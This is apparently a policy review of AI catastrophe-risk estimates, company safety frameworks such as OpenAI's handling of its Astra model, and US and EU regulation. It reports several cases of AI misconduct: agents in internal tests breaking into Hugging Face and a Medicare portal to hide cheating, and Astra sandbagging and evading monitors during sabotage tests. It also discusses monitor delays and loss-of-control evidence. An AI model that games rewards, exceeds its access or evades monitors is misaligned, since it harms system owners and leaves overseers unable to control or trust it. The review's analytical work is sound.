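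| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%. Competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states, had one of the largest drops. Experts may consider racing easier to reduce than most dangers, although Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk that starts high also has more room to fall.

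The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how often the risks would occur together, as well as on these individual figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, it would be 85%. With the reported figures and as much overlap as possible, it would be 21.5%, the figure for the likeliest risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they caution that their results do not imply a high one, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories themselves also overlap. An AI system that helped make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two.

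The individual figures are also open to doubt. The participants were AI risk specialists, many perhaps drawn to the survey by their concern, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The $100 billion threshold also makes the definition of catastrophe much easier to meet than the death toll alone would. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The survey is more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating their size.

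### Why risk models struggle with combinations

A risk model could in principle replace some of this guesswork. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed two main approaches. The first breaks a scenario into steps and estimates how often somebody attempts an attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would follow. It then estimates how much AI changes each number. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

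Both have trouble with combinations. A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

Assuming that the steps of an attack are independent can cause a large error. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success on average. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. But suppose the attacker is equally likely to have a strong AI model, which succeeds at each step 19% of the time, or a weak one, which succeeds 1% of the time. The average for each step is still 10%, but the attack now succeeds 0.34% of the time, more than three times as often.

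A Bayesian network can represent such links, but a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also can't represent feedback loops, such as a race that weakens safeguards, which lets companies move faster and intensifies the race.

Carlucci and colleagues think the step-by-step method does not work at all for loss of control. Researchers have no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophe to learn from, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. Carlucci and colleagues instead use methods from aviation and other dangerous industries to look for hazards in how people, software and rules interact, even when no single part has failed.

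They applied these methods to an imaginary AI developer pieced together from public company documents, laws and research. One concern was a 30-minute monitoring delay, because a monitor that works as designed can still be too late to stop a fast agent. They also found that the documents identify somebody who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can restrict it. Real companies may well have such a person, but outsiders can't check. A company can act on findings like these straight away, even though they don't produce a probability.

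### The evidence for each component

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight abilities or tendencies that a loss of control might involve. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability or tendency, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

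They rated six of the eight "weakly plausible": agency, strategic deception, reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the trainers did not intend), self-preservation, persuasion, and goal misgeneralisation (carrying the wrong goal into new situations). They called models' ability to copy themselves and keep running without help "speculative" because the evidence was contradictory. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

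"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a low probability. The studies mostly found signs of the six properties, but in artificial settings, and none gave strong reason to expect the same behaviour in real use. The choice of studies probably favoured striking results, which makes the modest ratings more informative. Uuk and colleagues also did not model how the properties work together, so their ratings can't be multiplied to estimate the risk of losing control.

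The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and later evidence has already weakened some of its findings. It found no confirmation that reward hacking arises under natural conditions, but a year later OpenAI's agents, while still in a test, broke into a real company's servers to hide their cheating. The review's low rating for situational awareness also looks dated, because models now often suspect that they are being tested.

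### The critique of catastrophe probabilities

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have long disputed predictions of environmental doom, think it is a mistake to put a number on "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. They want people to examine how a disaster could happen and the assumptions behind each estimate. Like other sceptics, they blame the Hugging Face breach on training and poor security, and they see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

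They also object to treating extinction as the standard. They describe a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. A government that cared only about extinction would ignore the risk of such a war.

This last objection is persuasive, and Sienicki and Sienicki give another reason to look at more than the worst outcome. They separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that 10 of those catastrophes are permanent. A safeguard that prevents 80 of the 90 recoverable ones raises the permanent share from 10% to 50%. Anyone who looked only at that share would reject the safeguard, even though it prevents most catastrophes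 and makes nobody worse off.

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was in an internal test, but its task was ordinary research. The Breakthrough Journal therefore goes too far when it says every high-profile incident involved models in contexts explicitly designed to test their limits. If the breaches happened because training rewarded cheating and security was poor, the same causes could produce worse breaches with more capable models.

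Narayanan and Kapoor (*AI as Normal Technology*) make a narrower objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They support forecasting in general, but point out that estimates of extinction from AI don't come from any validated model. A government has to be able to explain why it is restricting people's freedom, and citing an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't do that.

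### Questions that have answers

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking not only how probable a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

You know that one face of the die has a star and two are blank, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6 and the evidence against it is 2/6. The other 3/6 is ignorance. Lohn calls the evidence for a star Belief. He calls 1 minus the evidence against a star Plausibility, which here is 4/6. Somebody who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star, but that answer doesn't show that half the die is unseen.

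In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. Lohn shows that this could mean 25% certainty that it will happen, 75% certainty that it won't and no ignorance, or 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't and 99.6% ignorance. In the first case, a government should weigh the costs and benefits of acting now. In the second, it has much more to gain from learning about the risk and from taking precautions that would be worthwhile either way.

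*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-related losses of every size, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest losses at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Nobody can wait to see whether that forecast is right, but people can check the same forecasters' predictions of smaller losses. A good record on those would be some reason to trust their estimates for the largest losses, though a weak one if the largest disasters have different causes.

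An operator can answer more specific questions without a forecast. The electricity company can check whether its agent and its monitor run on the same model, how many commands the agent could issue before anyone noticed a problem, and who has the authority to switch the agent off at three in the morning. It can also check what happened the last time the monitor raised an alarm.

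## Tiers set by what a model can do and who builds it

A company can decide in advance what it will do if its next model could help cause a catastrophe, even if it cannot estimate the chance of one. Many AI safety rules take this approach by dividing models or developers into tiers with different requirements. Each tier has a trigger, a measurable fact that places a model or developer in it, such as a test result, the amount of computation used in training, or the developer's revenue.

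### If-then commitments

AI companies' own tiers began as if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*: if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help. The commitment requires little of developers until such a model is close, so people who disagree about when one will arrive can still agree on it.

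Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might arrive soon and would carry either a realistic chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. They should also be hard to safeguard against. If a simple fix would remove the danger, the developer should adopt it straight away instead of waiting for a trigger.

Most tests are much easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer questions about pathogens is very unlikely to be able to guide an amateur in making a biological weapon, but answering them all doesn't show that a model can. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, its developer would have no practical way to show that the model lacked the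 dangerous capability, and should act as if the model had it.

### OpenAI's Astra, from test to release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took a model called Astra through each step of such a commitment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two capability levels in each area. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases the model. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above California's threshold for a catastrophe.

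A model reaches the Critical tier in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so staff built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system.

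OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical capability. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, the first time it had placed any model at that level.

The safeguards had to deal with both criminals and the model itself. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. At those rates, someone who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time against Astra and more than 99% of the time against Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that detects misuse and closer monitoring of high-risk users.

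OpenAI tested the model's own behaviour by recreating the conditions of the Hugging Face breach. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though even zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

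OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, initially limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The company concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to avoid monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

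### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused several activities that summer, not all because of the Critical designation. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it announced a pause on only those Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before confirming the designation.

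OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring under the new controls takes computation equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The aim was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in that hour, and for the released version of Astra, OpenAI added monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically.

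OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had left that standard blank. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it announced a rewrite on 18 August, when Astra was already close to release, and was still using the 2025 definition on 1 September. If the controls introduced in August count as the missing standard, OpenAI probably kept its commitment. However, it both wrote the standard and judged whether Astra met it, while it had a product waiting for release.

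The commitment still gave OpenAI a reason to look for the capability, announce it and spend heavily on controls. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. That month Anthropic concluded that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

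### The three main company frameworks

Anthropic has moved away from fixed if-then rules. Its first policy, in 2023, listed the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, and for each it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

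Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own commitments. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it at roughly level 4 of the five-level security scale for AI companies. It promises that its own protections for such a model will be at least as strong as its existing ones and cover more kinds of use, and that it will propose policies to governments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months.

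Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe risks and, since April, lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level so that staff can prepare before a model reaches it. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. If such a model could speed up AI research, the company also needs a safety case before high-risk internal use.

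| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research and misalignment |
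| Levels | Four separate thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and critical |
| Main requirement | Planned safeguards and public risk reports | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels |

A model can therefore be in the top tier at one company and meet no threshold at another. Anthropic's four thresholds do not include cyberattacks. Its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability did not depend on any of them.

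The companies also set different thresholds for self-improvement. OpenAI's measure for Critical is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, at least partly because of AI. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's measure would be triggered too late. Seven months at five times the normal speed would bring almost three years of progress, while seven months at double speed would bring 14 months of progress. OpenAI would also treat a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as Critical. Such an agent could appear earlier but is hard to define.

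The same critique suggests stopping when an independent body judges that models have reached a 50% time horizon of two months on METR's tasks. That would be clearer, but METR's 2026 task suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so somebody would first have to build much longer tests. Anthropic had similar trouble when it required a sixfold safety margin, measured in training computation, between its tests and the dangerous level. It dropped the figure because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely.

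### How companies can relax their rules

All three frameworks let a company take its competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may accept a release partly because similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. It may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

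The argument for such clauses is sound. If criminals can get the same help from a careless competitor, strict safeguards at one company prevent little harm and may drive away honest customers. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets it.

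Anthropic's commitments to delay depend even more on its rivals. Once it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it promises to hold back in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one is careless, which seems the most likely situation in a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and its six-week delay in November shows that it can act without being obliged to.

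If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by what others are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. The company must also say publicly when it considers the absolute risk high. Such disclosure is better than quietly weakening a safeguard, because governments would then know that a company thought the danger was serious and was proceeding anyway.

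The companies can also rewrite their own policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's February rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its commitments, though many readers had taken them as binding. Someone deciding how far to rely on a company's promise should therefore consider both its content and who can change it.

### When the government asks for a delay

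In 2026 the US government also influenced releases directly. It asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about their hacking abilities, and Anthropic later released them again. It then asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while the government assessed it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

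Officials can make such requests quickly, and may know about threats that a company doesn't. But a developer can't prepare for an unpublished threshold, and the public can't tell whether the government treats all companies alike. The limits on GPT-5.6 applied only to customer access, so they did not stop OpenAI's internal agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, from breaking into Hugging Face that same month.

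### Tiers based on expected harm

A capability is dangerous only if somebody, or the model itself, can turn it into harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, therefore proposes basing tiers on the likelihood and severity of harm. In its illustration, society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. Developers would estimate the risk before training and update the estimate during training, before release and after release, with a safety margin for measurement error.

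A harm-based tier can let developers choose their safeguards. Suppose a regulator limits expected harm to $100 million a year, and a model has a 2% annual chance of enabling a $10 billion cyberattack. The expected harm is $200 million a year, so the developer must halve it but can do so in the cheapest way. Caputo and colleagues call this a risk budget. They think it may work better for the regulator to prescribe particular safeguards for each tier while the science is immature, or if the regulator does not trust companies to weigh cost against safety.

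The 2% is hard to estimate. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the expected harm is between $20 million and $2 billion. At the low end the developer doesn't have to do anything, and at the high end it must prevent 95% of the harm. A safety margin would require the stricter response, but then the estimate would add little beyond a reason to be cautious.

Estimates of misuse also need information about criminals and terrorists that AI companies don't have. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply it. Cyberattacks are the most promising place to start, because defenders already record many of them and small incidents should appear before large ones. Loss of control is much harder to estimate because its possible outcomes vary widely. Caputo and colleagues would use detailed scenarios where numbers would be misleading, and capability tests where scenarios also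 fail.

Caputo and colleagues also want a way to count a model's benefits, but they have no good method for comparing, say, a small chance of a terrorist attack with a small chance of curing a disease. Companies now mostly decide how much risk is acceptable, but Caputo and colleagues believe governments and the public should.

Harm-based tiers are better in principle, because they could put the electricity company's drafting assistant and its grid agent in different tiers. For now, they seem most useful as a check on capability tiers, because a developer that has to explain how a test score could lead to deaths may find that its threshold is in the wrong place.

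### Computation and company size

Legislators have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to measure. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

A developer can estimate how much computation training will take before it begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But computation is an unreliable guide to how dangerous a model will be. DeepSeek-R1, which made the race with China seem more urgent, used only one twenty-fifth of the computation that triggers California's rules, and as training methods improve, more capable models will stay below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, along with many harmless ones.

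Revenue has a different weakness. It spares small companies the paperwork, but a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell may have almost none.

SB 53 largely lets developers decide what goes in their safety frameworks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives promises like OpenAI's some legal force. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law defines these narrowly. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and exposed no model weights.

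New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles the Californian law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An audit could reveal whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders can't learn from reading the framework. The value of an audit depends on how reliably the auditors find problems.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that the law should regulate the largest developers as organisations rather than focus on individual models. The rules could apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a threshold. Regulators would then examine each company's security, internal testing and management as a whole.

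The incidents of 2026 strengthen this argument. The agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were in internal tests, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late for both. An entity trigger also doesn't need updating whenever a developer finds a more efficient way to train. It mainly misses small companies that copy or modify a powerful model, especially one whose weights are public. A law could use both triggers, with duties for large developers and narrower ones for anyone whose model passes a capability threshold.

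### Washington in December 2026

These state laws have no binding federal equivalent. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI in general. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

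Members of Congress have made three main proposals, and none has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, all three include a regulator within the Commerce Department, government evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. All three would leave stricter state laws in force. They differ in how much they would require of developers.

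- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

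Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently, it would grow about 23-fold in that time, so any threshold written into the law might need revising before anyone enforced it.

### Light-touch rules or licences

Supporters of light-touch rules would require companies to publish their safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but would let them release models without permission. Their best argument is that nobody knows enough to write detailed requirements. Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of future safeguards because it found them too rigid, and a regulator that made the same mistake would take longer to correct it. Licences can also protect large companies from competitors that can't afford the process. Delays cause harm too, because defenders can't use a model like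 Astra to find flaws in hospital software while a regulator studies it.

Supporters of licensing reply that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. A fine or a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic, and the company responsible could not pay for the damage. They also object to letting developers judge their own products under commercial pressure. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

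Whether a review justifies the delay it causes depends on how well the regulator can detect danger. Suppose a review delays a model at a cost of $1 billion in lost benefits, and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The review breaks even if it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point, as it would if 2% of such models would cause one and reviewers stopped half of those. If a model has only a 0.1% chance of causing one, even a perfect review would not be worth the delay.

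This favours licences for a small top tier and lighter rules for everyone else. Publishing plans and reporting incidents take so little effort that they are worthwhile even if the sceptics are right about the risk, and they would give a future licensing body the evidence it needs. The licence would have to cover internal use as well as public release.

### The same tier for every job

All these triggers except expected harm mainly concern the model or its developer, so they depend little on what a customer does with the model. If the electricity company's drafting assistant and grid agent run on the same model, they are in the same tier. Giving the agent control of another hundred circuit breakers doesn't change the computation used to train the model, its score on a capability test, or its developer's revenue.

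The company frameworks partly account for deployment. OpenAI requires a new assessment when a significant change, such as a major new feature, makes the old one outdated. Google DeepMind considers how widely it will release a model. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI goes furthest, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. But a developer may never learn that a customer has connected its model to a power grid, and the customer hasn't made any of these commitments.

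SB 53 has the same gap. A large developer has to meet the law's requirements even if every customer uses its model to write letters. But if an electricity company gives a smaller model, trained with 10²⁵ operations, full control of a regional grid, the company has no duties under the law. The model's developer has none either if it has never trained a larger model.

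## Tiers set by where and how a system is used

A rule triggered by the deployment instead of the model can treat the electricity company's drafting assistant and its grid agent differently. The trigger might be the setting a system works in, its authority there, or how much it does without a person's approval. Such a rule can also put duties on the electricity company itself.

Of the frameworks below, only the European Union's is binding law. The rest are proposals or voluntary guidance.

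### Critical infrastructure in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the law's four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses. A third group, including chatbots, has only transparency duties, and most other AI has almost no duties.

AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk if its provider intends it as a "safety component" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database among the duties for high-risk systems.

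In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) proposed a narrow reading of this category, in which a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical damage that could hurt people or property. Tools that only inform staff, optimise performance or provide cybersecurity don't count. The operator must also be a "critical entity" that its national government has designated under a separate directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that the same system falls outside the category if an undesignated company runs it.

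The draft gives several examples for electricity grids:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the site | Yes |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warnings of likely outages, which engineers then act on | No |
| Demand forecasts for optimising the grid | No |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example for 15-minute intervals | No |

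In the last example, the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead the operator and the market, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still leaves the system out because the link to the harm isn't direct.

The examples also seem inconsistent with the general part of the guidelines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Yet the Commission excludes the outage warnings partly because engineers decide what to do with them, and treats the anomaly detector as high-risk even though it also supports human decisions. An electricity company would struggle to tell which example its own system resembles.

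A more basic weakness is that the draft classifies systems mainly by what they protect, when the danger may lie in what they can damage. It clearly covers a fire alarm in a data centre, but it might not cover an agent that could black out a city if the provider describes the agent's purpose as saving money.

### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force six days before that date, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

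One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. The final guidelines are expected by the end of 2026, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026).

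Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private electricity company that installs a grid agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting any of the high-risk duties, while a rival that spends another month on testing would have to meet them all. The exemption also gives the first company a reason not to redesign its agent. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, the exemption could be short-lived, because operators may want to replace the model several times a year.

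### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposed a different trigger in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) counts how many of three properties an AI system has to a high degree:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight.
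- Generality is strong if it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence. OpenAI's o3 model is strong in generality and intelligence. The number of properties in which a system is strong determines its risk tier (RT), except that any system that uses very large amounts of computation is in RT4.

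| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | None of the three is strong | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One is strong | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT2 | Two are strong | Registration | Approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | All three are strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
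| RT4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or over 10²⁰ a second in use | Banned | Banned |

The ban would last until countries agreed to lift it. The limit on use corresponds to about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips working together. A cluster of that size would reach the training limit in less than four months.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads FLI, published his own version in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. He would accept a safety case in RT3, where FLI requires a mathematical proof. The difference matters because an agent built on a leading 2026 model is probably strong in all three properties. FLI describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes and hopes AI will soon write programs that people can verify instead. Until then, its version of RT3 would effectively ban most advanced agents.

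Aguirre also counts autonomy as strong if somebody could easily make the system autonomous. Under FLI's wording, a chatbot built on a leading model is in RT2 and moves to RT3 when somebody turns it into an agent. Under Aguirre's, it is probably in RT3 from the start, since adding the software is easy. His wording is harder to evade, but operators lose most of the reward for keeping a person in charge.

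He closes another loophole in how developers count computation. When a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, its developer would have to count the large model's training too. That would stop DeepSeek and others from staying below a limit just by copying a bigger model's abilities into a smaller one.

The count does not depend on what a system is connected to. An agent that is strong in all three properties is in RT3 even if it only sorts a company's old invoices. A specialised program that controls a dam's gates expertly and without supervision is in RT2. For catastrophic risk, the dam program may well deserve the stricter treatment.

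### Apollo's procedure, step by step

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research start with the deployment setting instead. Their procedure separates high-stakes deployments from others and then narrows what the system can do, though it has no numbered tiers. Suppose the electricity company wants its agent to dispatch power on a regional grid, which means deciding every few minutes how much each power station generates.

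1. The company examines the deployment context. A grid control room is critical infrastructure and dispatch affects everyone connected to it, so the deployment is high-stakes. The company then works out how a failure could spread to other systems, partly by having a team attack the system on purpose.
2. It reviews each affordance. The agent needs weather forecasts, but a one-way feed can supply them without an internet connection. It does need a link to the power stations, so the company lists everything that link makes possible, including shutting them all down at once.
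3. It sets permissions. The agent might change a station's output by a few per cent at a time but have no authority to disconnect one. For each permission, the company compares the benefit of letting the agent act without approval with the added risk.
4. It plans for an agent that tries to talk staff into relaxing these limits, for example by making sure that the engineers who work with it every day can't extend its authority themselves.

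The procedure leaves the decisive judgements to the company. It does not specify how much risk is too much, so two companies could follow every step and give the same agent very different powers.

### Access tiers and deployment licences

Two proposals from 2026 would let an outside body make some of these judgements. Both are designs, not trials.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose tiers that determine who may use a system. Tier 1, for learning, is open to everyone, including anonymous users. Tier 2, for research and development, requires more identification and monitoring as capability rises. Tier 3, for the most capable systems and those with the most serious consequences, is open only to vetted organisations, whose access the provider logs and can revoke.

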